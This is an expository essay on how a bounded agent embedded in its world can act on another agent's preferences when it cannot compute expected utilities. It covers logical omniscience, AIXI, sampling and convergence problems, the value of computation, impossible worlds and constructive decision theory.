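# Acting on another agent's preferences without being able to compute expected utilities

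## Expected utility, possible worlds and agents smaller than their world

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its actions will cause. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. This advice suits an agent that has already drawn every conclusion its information supports. People, animals and machines have not, so researchers in agent foundations, a field between philosophy, logic and computer science, are looking for a theory of good choice that fits them.

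A steward who runs an estate for an absent owner has to rank the available actions by the owner's preferences, and so does a machine that works for a person. The standard advice is to average the owner's utility over every way the world could be. No steward can compute that average, and it is not obvious what to do instead.

### The standard rule

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the rule with the example of someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom that might be a delicious paddy straw or a deadly death cap. Utilities measure how strongly the agent wants an outcome, here +1 for a good meal, −1 for going hungry and −100 for death. Credences measure how strongly the agent believes something, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The agent has a credence of 0.8 that the mushroom is a paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a death cap. Eating it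 then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of −1. The agent should leave it, even though the most likely result of eating it is a good meal.

A utility function assigns such a number to every outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" for whatever moves the agent to act, which need not be pleasure or self-interest. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may therefore be following her own utility function.

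In the general version of the rule, possible worlds take the place of outcomes. A possible world is a complete and logically consistent way things could be. It settles every question, including what the agent does. The number of worlds is therefore very large, since just fifty independent yes-or-no facts give 2^50 of them, more than a quadrillion. On the received view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes it, the things an agent believes are sets of worlds. To believe that it is raining is to believe that the actual world is one of the rainy ones. If there are finitely many worlds, the agent's credence in a statement is the sum of its credences in the worlds where the statement is true. For example, if nothing matters except how two dice land, there are 36 worlds. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that an agent with credence 1/36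 in each must have credence 1/4 that both dice land below 4, because this happens in nine of the 36 worlds.

Expected utility then takes this form:

EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) × U(w)

Here a is an action, U(w) is the utility of the world w, P(w | a) is the agent's credence in w on the supposition that it takes action a, and Σ_w means "add up over all worlds". If the only facts that vary are the kind of mushroom and whether the agent eats it, there are four worlds. On the supposition that the agent eats the mushroom, the two worlds where it doesn't have credence 0, the other two have credences 0.8 and 0.2, and the sum is −19.2 as before. *Supposition and Choice* presents a sum of this form as common ground between two rival versions of decision theory. In one, supposing a means asking what the agent would believe if it learned that it was going to do a, and in the other it means asking what doing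 a would cause.

An agent starts with a prior, its credences before it has observed anything, and changes these credences as evidence arrives. The standard method, conditionalization, sets the credence of every world that conflicts with the evidence to 0 and scales up the rest in proportion so that they add up to 1. If the agent with the dice sees the first one land below 4, eighteen worlds remain, each with credence 1/18, and its credence that both dice are below 4 rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Theories that use credences of this kind are called Bayesian.

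As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, the rule of maximizing expected utility specifies which action to take but not how to arrive at it, so an agent doesn't have to work through the sum. A habit that reliably leads to the best action satisfies the rule as well as a calculation would, and often better, since calculating takes time and effort. This answers the objection that a rational shopper would have to compute probabilities at every step of the way to the shop. It is less useful to an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where no habit has a record of success. The textbook's ideal agents avoid this difficulty because they don't need to calculate. If their evidence entails that an action is best, they are already certain that it is.

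### Logical omniscience

That last property is logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. It enters the formula through the possible worlds, which are all consistent. A theorem, meaning a statement that follows from logic or mathematics alone, is therefore true at every world. The agent's credence in a statement is the sum of its credences in the worlds where that statement is true, and its credences in all the worlds sum to 1. Every theorem therefore gets credence 1, however hard it is to prove, and every contradiction gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* derives the result in the same way. Similarly, if an ordinary belief A entails B, then B is true at every world where A is true, so the agent cannot be less confident of B than of A.

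Real agents are clearly far from this. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that almost everyone accepts, so the laws of probability require confidence in it. Hardly anyone who hears the offer has that confidence, because they have not done the working, and no measurement of the world would help. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, such as the output of a known program that one has not yet run. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe and is still unsure of most of what follows from them.

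People also learn by reducing this kind of uncertainty. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of general relativity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had recorded the oddity at least fifty years earlier, and Newton's theory did not entail it. Einstein rightly became more confident of his theory, though he had only finished a calculation and had observed nothing new. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, conditionalization has trouble with this case because it changes credences only when new evidence comes in.

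Some Bayesians reply that omniscience is a simplification to relax step by step, as physicists begin with frictionless planes and add friction later. Others reply that it is a standard agents should try to approach even though none can meet it. Both replies seem reasonable for a theory that judges beliefs from the outside, but they offer less to an agent that has to decide now. The ideal credence in "181 and 457" is 1, and knowing that an ideal credence exists does not help somebody with ten seconds decide how much to bet on that pair of numbers and how much on another.

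### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

An agent that could satisfy the standard theory would need an unusual relation to its surroundings, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold in mind the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He is uncertain only about which game it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is in the world she is trying to affect. Her own decision is a fact about that world, and because she is only a part of it, she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole.

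The mathematical counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that AIXI tries to accumulate. Since AIXI does not know what its environment is, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior. For each available action, AIXI works out the rewards that each remaining program would return up to the final step, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest weighted total. This is an expected utility calculation in which the programs are the possible worlds and total reward is the utility. AIXI is uncomputable,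 meaning that no program could carry out its procedure in full, even with unlimited time. The environments it considers are all computable, so Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI consists of a more powerful kind of stuff than anything it reasons about.

They call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic; a plainer word is "external". An agent that is larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, think through the consequences of every course of action, and, if it is unsure which environment it faces, consider every candidate at once. An embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and acts on, can do none of these things in any straightforward way. A fully detailed model of its world would have to include a fully detailed model of itself, which would already be as large as the agent. Other complications are that no clean boundary separates its inputs and outputs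 from everything else, that it can reason about and alter itself, and that it is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings.

Demski and Garrabrant worry that AIXI explains intelligent choice only by making the chooser much bigger than everything it chooses about. They say they are not complaining that nobody can build AIXI, since a theorist may study a procedure that no machine could run if the idealised version explains something about the versions that machines do run. In their view, Emmy needs more than a rough approximation to AIXI, because several of her problems never arise for AIXI.

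### A principal and a helper

An embedded agent's goal may be to satisfy another agent's preferences. The other agent is then the principal, and the embedded agent is the helper. The two may be a person and an AI system, or an agent and a more capable successor it builds. Demski and Garrabrant group both pairs under one problem and add a third, an agent and its later self, because they regard an embedded agent's future self as another part of its environment.

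The standard rule adapts to the new goal with a single substitution:

EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) × U_principal(w)

The helper still uses its own credences but now uses the principal's utilities. This mixture is legitimate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a company board that asks how best to promote shareholder value given certain shared information. Neither the utilities nor the credences used to answer that question need match those of any board member.

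The mixture affects which of the principal's wishes the helper adopts. Someone who wants a hammer may want it only to hang a picture, and only because they believe a hammer will work. The textbook calls this a derived desire, in contrast to basic desires, which do not depend on beliefs in this way. A helper that knows the wall is solid concrete should not bring the hammer. Assigning utilities to whole worlds handles this case, at least in theory, because each world specifies whether the picture hangs, so the principal's mistaken belief about the means does not enter the calculation.

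The substitution also raises the question of what the principal's utilities are and how the helper can learn them. An agent acting for itself does not have to look up its own utilities, since they summarise what already moves it, but U_principal is a fact about another agent. Suppose the helper is choosing whether to serve the mushroom, with the same credences as before, so that serving it has an expected utility of −19.2. The helper should throw the mushroom away if the principal puts going hungry at −1, but serve it if the principal puts going hungry at −30. Further study of mushrooms would not tell the helper which principal it has. The helper does not need the exact figure, only whether it lies above or below −19.2.

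The agent being helped may not have a ready-made expected utility to find. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything. Its ontology, the kinds of things it takes the world to contain, may make no sense to the adult. The adult can also make it seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions.

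In that example the helper is more capable than the principal, which is the usual case of interest. Demski and Garrabrant remark that a helper has to be "bigger" in some sense than the agent it helps, or it could not be more capable. In what follows, the helper is therefore small relative to the world and to the computation that determines the principal's preferences, not relative to the principal. It has too little memory to hold an exact model of the world it belongs to, and too little time or memory to finish that computation before it must act.

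Even if a principal's preferences are in its head and the helper is far larger than a head, the facts that fix those preferences can go well beyond anything the principal has worked out. In chess, for example, Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White has a strategy that guarantees victory, or Black has one, or each side can force a draw, and the same reasoning applies to any position. Imagine a principal that wants only to end up with a position from which it could force a win. The utility of each world is then 1 or 0, and the rules of chess fix which. The helper may know the rules, understand the wish exactly and beat the principal in every game they play, and still be unable to say, for most positions, whether the utility is 1 or 0. It could write a short program to compute the answer, but it could not wait for the program to finish. An agent that met the standard theory's demands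 would already be certain of the answer, since the answer for a given position is the same at every possible world.

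## Why the helper cannot compute the sum

In the chess example, the helper knows a program that would determine its principal's utility but cannot wait for the program to finish. This is one of six obstacles that can prevent a helper from computing expected utility. A faster computer would ease only some of them, because "cannot compute" has several meanings.

Some quantities, such as AIXI's choices, are uncomputable, meaning that no program could produce them even with unlimited time and memory. Others are intractable, meaning that a program could produce them in principle but would need more time or memory than the helper will ever have. The prime factors of 82,717 are neither uncomputable nor intractable. Someone with only ten seconds has not computed them yet, but could probably do so in ten minutes with a pencil.

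### Too many worlds

Suppose only 300 yes-or-no facts matter to the principal. These facts allow 2^300 possible worlds, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that evaluated a billion billion worlds per second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The sum is finite and a short program could describe it, so it is computable, but intractable if the helper evaluates the worlds one at a time.

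A Bayesian network can describe the helper's credences with fewer numbers. It is a diagram with one node for each fact and an arrow from each fact to the facts that depend directly on it. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, each node needs at most eight numbers, so 2,400 numbers describe credences over all 2 × 10^90 worlds. This solves the storage problem, but calculating with the network can still take too long. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks, which means working out the probability of one fact given some others, is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would also provide a fast way to solve many scheduling, routing and logic problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

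Cooper's result concerns the worst case. Inference is quick in some networks, such as those whose arrows form a simple tree. A helper can also ignore facts that its action leaves unchanged, if they add the same utility whether or not it acts, and some proposals about the principal's world model build on this. But the helper doesn't choose the world it works in, and that world may not have a structure that allows these shortcuts.

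### Samples that miss the disaster

A helper could estimate an expected utility without summing over every world if it drew worlds at random according to its credences, looked up the utility of each and took the average. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of draws and on how widely the utilities vary, and hardly at all on the number of worlds.

Estimating expected utility from sampled worlds is unreliable when utility varies greatly between them. For example, a plan might gain 5 in almost every world but lose 10 million in one world in a million. The rare loss contributes −10 to the expected utility, which is therefore about −5, so the helper should reject the plan. If the helper samples 10,000 worlds, the chance that none contains the disaster is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. It then sees only gains of 5 and adopts the plan. If it draws the disaster once, its estimate is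 about −995, which is far too low. The estimates would average out correctly over many repetitions, but the helper chooses only once. It would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of drawing the disaster at least once, and about 100 million to estimate the disaster's contribution to within roughly 10%.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) studies AI programs that differ in fitness, and the problem can persist there even when nearly all the probability ends up near a single level of fitness. The expected utility need not approach the utility typical of that level, and a small chance of one catastrophic program can even drive it towards minus infinity. The paper proves that this cannot happen if fitness has an upper limit and the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness. More data would not replace the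 assumption about utilities.

Engineers who study rare failures often sample the dangerous cases more heavily and then give each one less weight to compensate. This works well when somebody already knows which cases are dangerous. A helper in an unfamiliar situation would have to identify the disastrous cases before it could oversample them. Sampling also requires the helper to determine the utility of each world it draws, which may be the hardest part.

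### The helper's own reasoning is part of the world

An embedded agent's full model of its world would have to include the agent itself and the reasoning it is using the model for. If a helper tried to predict its own decision by running a copy of its reasoning, the copy would start another copy, and so on without end. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same loop between two agents that simulate each other, which can arise naturally when a helper and a principal try to anticipate each other.

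More memory would not always help, because an accurate model can be impossible for other reasons. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong, so any map will be inaccurate, however detailed. A helper would be in the same position if it had to announce a forecast to a principal determined to defy it.

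The usual way to calculate P(w | a), the credence in a world w given an action a, is to divide the credence in "w and a" by the credence in a. This also fails for a logically omniscient helper that knows its own program. Such a helper knows which action it will take, so its credence in every other action is 0, and the calculation for those actions is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Agents that reason by proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, so the additional thinking time causes the mistake. The proof is of the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If the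 agent proved this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this can also prove the statement.

An agent that sometimes acts at random avoids giving any action a credence of 0 and can learn from the results. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that the results of taking an action at random may be a poor guide to the results of taking it routinely. For example, a guard who steals once, unpredictably, may escape notice, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character would not hire a habitual thief.

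### Computable credences leave something out

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms leaves some statements undecided if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a program can list it. Demski and Garrabrant note that, similarly, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that a sufficiently rich theory entails. The helper's credences must therefore either be uncomputable or conflict with logic somewhere. Better hardware would not remove this limit, because it applies to every program.

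If the helper starts with somewhat inconsistent credences and tries to reduce the inconsistency by updating on each new proof, its credences swing wildly and do not settle on sensible estimates, according to Demski and Garrabrant. This happens because a computable prior of this kind contains no hypothesis that is correct about all the consequences.

The ordinary rules of probability require a credence of 1 in every theorem, proved or not. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that an ideal Bayesian would be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who hasn't looked the digit up would be about 10% confident that it is a 7. Some authors have proposed that an entailment should constrain credences only once somebody has proved it, but as Garrabrant and colleagues reply, this leaves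 open what the credence should be until then. They propose logical induction, which sets credences like prices in a market.

The Dutch book argument for the rules of probability also depends on omniscience. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept even though together they guarantee a loss, and the argument is that only an agent that follows the rules is safe from one. Suppose a helper pays 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who knows from looking it up that the digit isn't a 7 can sell the ticket at no risk. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that an agent would have to be logically omniscient to avoid every such bet.

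### Sums that do not converge

Even with unlimited computing power, the helper could not compute the sum if the sum had no value. Suppose the outcomes have credences 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit. The sum would have a value if credences shrank fast enough to offset the growth in utilities, but *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that they do not for agents with a prior like AIXI's.

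His agent takes turns with its environment, and its utility depends on the endless sequence of perceptions it receives. The agent gives every computable environment a positive credence, with a minimum set by a computable function of the environment's description. Its utility function is computable and has no upper limit.

The proof uses B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that prints a huge number N, there is an environment that runs the program and then gives the agent perceptions with utility of at least N. The environment has a simple description if the program has one, so its guaranteed minimum credence falls only at a computable rate, while the largest available N grows like B(n). Infinitely many of these environments therefore add at least 1 each to the sum, which is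 either infinite or undefined. If the utility function has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent cannot use it to compare policies.

More observations do not solve this problem, because some environments of this kind always fit everything the agent has seen, and conditionalizing on those observations never lowers the agent's credence in them.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use a bounded utility function, one with a highest and a lowest possible value. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), an earlier paper by de Blanc, found that in its setting a computable utility function gives convergent sums if and only if it is bounded. An agent could also rule out some computable environments from the start. Or its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, as most people's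 does, since they care about their families and not only about seeing them. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions philosophically questionable. Without that assumption, his theorem does not apply, and whether the sum converges depends on the utility function.

This last escape is the most relevant to a helper, whose principal presumably cares about the world and not about the helper's perceptions. Bounding the utilities is harder for a helper than for an agent that acts for itself, because the utilities belong to the principal. If the helper imposes its own bound, it may maximize something the principal does not want. The principal's utilities may well be bounded, but the helper would have to find that out.

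Even then, there may be no best course of action. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than total reward, requires the utility function to be continuous. It gives an example without continuity in which the agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. This can happen even when utility never exceeds 1, for instance if acting at step n has utility 1 − 1/n and never acting has utility 0.

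### A utility that is itself a computation

All the obstacles so far would also affect an agent acting only for itself. A helper may also be unable to determine the utility of a world, even one it has described completely. Suppose what the principal wants depends on the output of a known program that would take the helper too long to run before it acts. Plan A is worth 10 to the principal if the program outputs 1 and −10 if it outputs 0. Plan B is worth 2 either way. The helper has observed everything it needs and is uncertain only about the output.

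If the helper's credence in an output of 1 is p, plan A is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. At p = 0.7 this is 4, so the helper prefers A. The plans are worth the same at p = 0.6, and below that the helper should switch to B. If it could run the program first, it would choose A after a 1 and B after a 0, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Running the program would raise the expected value by 3.6, so the helper should accept any delay or fee that lowers the payoff by less than that.

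In standard theory, running the program is worth nothing. Its output is the same at every possible world, so an omniscient agent has a credence of 1 or 0 in each possible output before the program starts. With or without the run, the agent chooses A and gets 10 if the output is 1, and chooses B and gets 2 if the output is 0.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal Bayesian agent always prefers to look at free evidence before it decides. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, treats such evidence as a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, such as the readings of a thermometer, each with a credence above 0, of which the agent will learn exactly one. "The program outputs 1" and "the program outputs 0" do not qualify, because one of them is true at no possible world. The theorem therefore explains why the helper should read a thermometer but not why it should run the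 program.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain to respond correctly to what it learns. Neth questions this assumption by noting that he prefers to grade papers without knowing the students' names, because he might give a name too much weight. The same caution applies to thinking. If the helper's run gave the wrong output 40% of the time and the helper trusted it anyway, the helper's expected utility would be 3.92, less than the 4 it could expect without running anything.

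Good saw that the probabilities and utilities of an agent with limited time cannot obey the standard axioms. He used the name "dynamic probability" for a credence that changes through thought alone, as a chess player's confidence does when they look a few moves further ahead. In the two-plan example, a credence of 0.7 breaks the axioms because the output is a logical matter and must have credence 1 or 0. The helper needs the value of 4 for plan A to choose sensibly, but that value breaks the axioms too. The output is the same in every world, so the sum over worlds can only be 10 or −10.

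### Deciding how long to think

A helper with a deadline also has to decide which calculations are worth doing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's standard definition of the value of a computation. This value is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value. If running the program in the two-plan example cost 1, the run would have a value of 2.6.

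Often the helper can complete only part of a calculation. *The Value of Knowledge* describes a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for observations that make a statement highly probable but not certain. The agent changes its credence in the statement, while its credences conditional on the statement, and on its negation, stay the same. The helper can apply this rule to an unfinished calculation. Suppose a test that takes little computation would raise p to 0.9 with probability 2/3 and lower it to 0.3 with probability 1/3. In the first case the helper would choose A, worth 8, and in the second B, worth 2. The average is 6, so the test is worth 2 before accounting for the computation it takes. A different test, equally likely to move p to 0.8 or 0.6, would be worth nothing, because A would still be at least as good as B after either result.

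Choosing what to compute also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. An agent that already reasons well may even do worse by selecting its computations perfectly than by working directly on the problem, since it would reach the same answer with more computation. Good's "type II" rationality, which maximizes expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation, runs into this difficulty. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that finding the ideal deliberation is often harder than the original decision.

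Russell and Subramanian suggest judging the agent's program instead of its individual actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, in the environments it will face, as any other program its machine could run. They show how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as an illustration. A program can fail this standard by being needlessly slow, but not because its machine is limited, since the alternatives have to run on the same machine. But comparing programs by expected utility still requires computing the sum, which is now the designer's job instead of the agent's. Demski and Garrabrant have a similar reservation about a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, which defines an agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the world. It is hard to see how this would help someone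 who is already in the world and has to act for a principal whose utility nobody has finished computing.

### Whether an approximation is good enough

The helper often doesn't need the exact sum, because it only has to rank its options. In the two-plan example, every credence above 0.6 leads to the same choice, so a very rough estimate may be good enough. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013) develops this approach for cases where a complete analysis is impossible. The system compares approximate methods by their expected benefits and drawbacks, and uses information about how fast each method's answers improve to decide when to act on a partial result. Chess programs that stop searching after a few seconds also act on partial results, and they beat even the best human players.

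The reply depends on the errors being small compared with the difference between the best option and the next best, and the helper may not be able to tell whether they are. In the sampling example, all 10,000 samples are gains of 5, so the estimate looks perfectly precise, but the plan's true value is −5.

Errors also do more damage when the helper picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 2.5. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this effect, which is known as the optimizer's curse. The estimate for each plan can be unbiased while the estimate for the chosen plan is still too high on average. Bayesian estimates avoid this bias by correcting for the noise, but they require the helper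 to compute with a good prior, which was the original problem.

Approximation also fails if the expected utility is undefined, because a longer calculation does not get any closer to it. If the expected utility exists, the method may still converge too late. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that is certain to find the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Horvitz's approach works best for calculations whose results improve steadily, but the program in the two-plan example may print nothing until the final step. A helper that stops it nine-tenths of the way through may still have only its credence of 0.7. If the helper then chooses plan A and the output would have been 0, the principal is 12 worse off than under plan B.

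## Decision theory with impossible worlds, or with no worlds at all

The helper in the two-plan example needs a credence of 0.7 that a certain program will output 1, but possible worlds allow only a credence of 0 or 1 in this claim. Some theorists allow intermediate credences by adding worlds that are logically impossible but that the agent cannot rule out. Others drop worlds and assign value directly to the things an agent can think about, such as "the program outputs 1".

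### Worlds the agent cannot rule out

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. A statement is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. Only people who know that a theorem is true then have to give it a credence of 1. Hacking did not assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. A person can know p and that p implies q, and still not know q, because they have never put the two together.

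Hacking applied this idea to the Dutch book argument. On his view, a set of bets exposes a fault in someone's credences only if it loses in every case that is possible for that person. The helper that bought a ticket on a distant digit of π could not rule out a 7, so the purchase was not irrational, even though the ticket loses in every logically possible world.

Adding impossible worlds enlarges the set of worlds but leaves the expected utility formula unchanged. The two-plan example needs a world where the program outputs 1, with credence 0.7, and a world where it outputs 0, with credence 0.3. The helper does not know which of the two is impossible. Plan A now gets its value of 4. The two outputs also divide the enlarged set of worlds into cases with credences above 0, as Good's theorem requires, so the theorem now explains why the helper should run the program if doing so has no downside.

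A theorist still has to decide which impossible worlds to add. If any set of statements can be a world, there are worlds where "A and B" is true and A is false, and the helper may be more confident of "A and B" than of A. If instead every world has to be closed under each single step of inference, it is also closed under every proof, since a proof is a chain of such steps, and the helper is logically omniscient again. The right set is somewhere in between and presumably depends on how much the agent has worked out.

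### Deriving the impossible worlds from preferences

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, uses the agent's choices to determine which worlds to add. He imagines a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not a 1, the box contains $200 in every possible world, so standard theory treats it as a sure $200. Someone who hasn't looked up the digit might still take the $100, which is evidence that they think the box may be empty. Their set of worlds should therefore include an impossible world where the box is empty.

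Expected utility theory usually rests on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The theorem begins with an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each world. If the preferences meet certain conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility for some credences and utilities. Savage suspected that any attempt to remove the theory's assumption of logical omniscience would lead to paradox, but he said he could not prove it.

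Lipman explains why impossible worlds can't simply be added to Savage's theory at the start. Suppose an agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and thinks each digit could be anything from 0 to 9. By Lipman's count this takes at least 100,000 worlds, although only one is truly possible. An act that was a single amount of money becomes a list of 100,000 amounts. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank all such lists, which is a strange requirement for an agent whose powers of thought are supposed to be limited. The theory also requires sensible preferences after any information the agent might receive. With impossible worlds, this would include the information that envelope a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a.

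Lipman therefore starts from ordinary worlds and acts. He assumes a list of sentences that somebody might tell the agent. He also assumes that, for each consistent set of these sentences, the agent has a ranking of the acts after hearing the set and reasoning about it in its own way. An ordinary expected utility maximizer ranks the acts the same way after any two sets that are true at the same worlds. If the agent's rankings differ after two such sets, Lipman adds an impossible world at which one set is true and the other is not.

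Lipman treats one set of sentences as at least as informative to the agent as another if the first entails the second and adding the second to the first leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. He proves that a suitable enlarged set of worlds exists if and only if this relation meets two conditions. It must be transitive, and a set X must be at least as informative as a set Y exactly when X is at least as informative as each sentence in Y. If a numerical scale can also represent each ranking, and one of two further technical assumptions holds, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds.

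The added worlds can be fairly simple. Lipman considers an agent that recognises everything that follows from any single sentence but may fail to combine sentences. He shows that this agent's impossible worlds can all be built from ordinary ones, by keeping what several ordinary worlds have in common and then pooling the results. For example, we can pool two worlds where the delivery arrives on time, one with the bridge closed and the other with it open. "The bridge is closed" is true in the pooled world because it is true in the first world. "If the bridge is closed, the delivery is late" is also true, because it is true in the second world, where the bridge is open. "The delivery is late" is not true in the pooled world, because it is true in neither of the two. This world fits someone who, as in Hacking's case, has never put the two facts together.

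The conditions exclude some of the agents that matter most here. An agent with ten minutes to think may be able to reason from X to Y, or from Y to Z, but not from X to Z, which violates transitivity. Lipman acknowledges that his theorem does not cover reasoning under a fixed limit of time or other resources, and any embedded agent with a deadline faces such a limit.

The credences and utilities in the theorem are also less informative than they look. An ordinary act specifies what happens only at the ordinary worlds, so the representation has to supply what the agent expects from the act at the impossible ones, and Lipman places no restrictions on these expectations. In one version of his proof, every world gets the same credence and utility equals money, so the match with the agent's rankings comes entirely from the expectations at impossible worlds. A helper would learn very little about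 a principal's utilities from such a representation.

Lipman uses the impossible worlds to describe what an agent does. A common objection to theories of limited reasoning is that the agent would have to solve an even harder problem to allocate its thinking optimally. Lipman dismisses this objection because, on his account, only the theorist does that calculation, as a way of describing the agent. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't help an agent that still has to choose.

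*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares impossible worlds with three other ways to model agents that miss consequences of their beliefs, including one in which an agent knows only what its own algorithm can compute. In some settings all four approaches can describe the same states of knowledge, but in others they cannot, especially when probabilities are involved. The choice between them therefore matters to a helper that has to weigh credences.

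### Acts as programs

Savage and Lipman both begin with a set of worlds, but people making real choices are not given one. Someone deciding whether to "buy 100 shares of IBM" has a description of an action and has to think up the circumstances in which it would turn out well or badly. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts from such descriptions.

In Blume and colleagues' theory, an agent has a finite list of basic actions and a finite list of yes-or-no questions about the world, called tests. It combines these into programs of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a test and a and b are actions or other programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, then buy IBM, else buy Google". The agent has preferences between programs. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there are worlds, outcomes, credences and utilities such that the agent prefers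 one program to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The worlds and outcomes, like the credences and utilities, are derived from the agent's preferences, so they all belong to the agent's view of the problem. Blume and colleagues also allow incomplete preferences, which may take several sets of credences or utilities to represent.

The main axiom is a cancellation rule. It applies to two equally long lists of programs that lead to the same basic actions the same number of times, however the tests come out, so neither list is better as a whole. If every program but the last in the first list is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the last program in the second list must be at least as good as the last in the first. For example, the first list could be "umbrella if it rains, else hat" and "hat if it rains, else umbrella", and the second could be "always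 umbrella" and "always hat". Both lists lead to one umbrella and one hat in any weather. An agent that likes "umbrella if it rains, else hat" at least as much as "always umbrella" must therefore like "always hat" at least as much as "hat if it rains, else umbrella". Both preferences amount to liking a hat at least as much as an umbrella in dry weather.

This axiom brings back some logical omniscience. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) point out in *Language-based Decisions* that it implies an agent is indifferent between any two programs that select the same basic action for every combination of test results. With many tests, an agent may have no practical way to check whether two complicated programs match. Blume and colleagues have a version for agents with limited reasoning that also uses impossible worlds, in which a test and its negation can both be true or both fail to be true.

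Even the basic version leaves the agent free to miss connections between different tests. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that Barbara McNeil and others published in 1982, in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group learned how many patients out of 100 survive. With surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. The other group learned how many die, so "90 live" became "10 die". Only 18% of those shown the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those shown the mortality figures.

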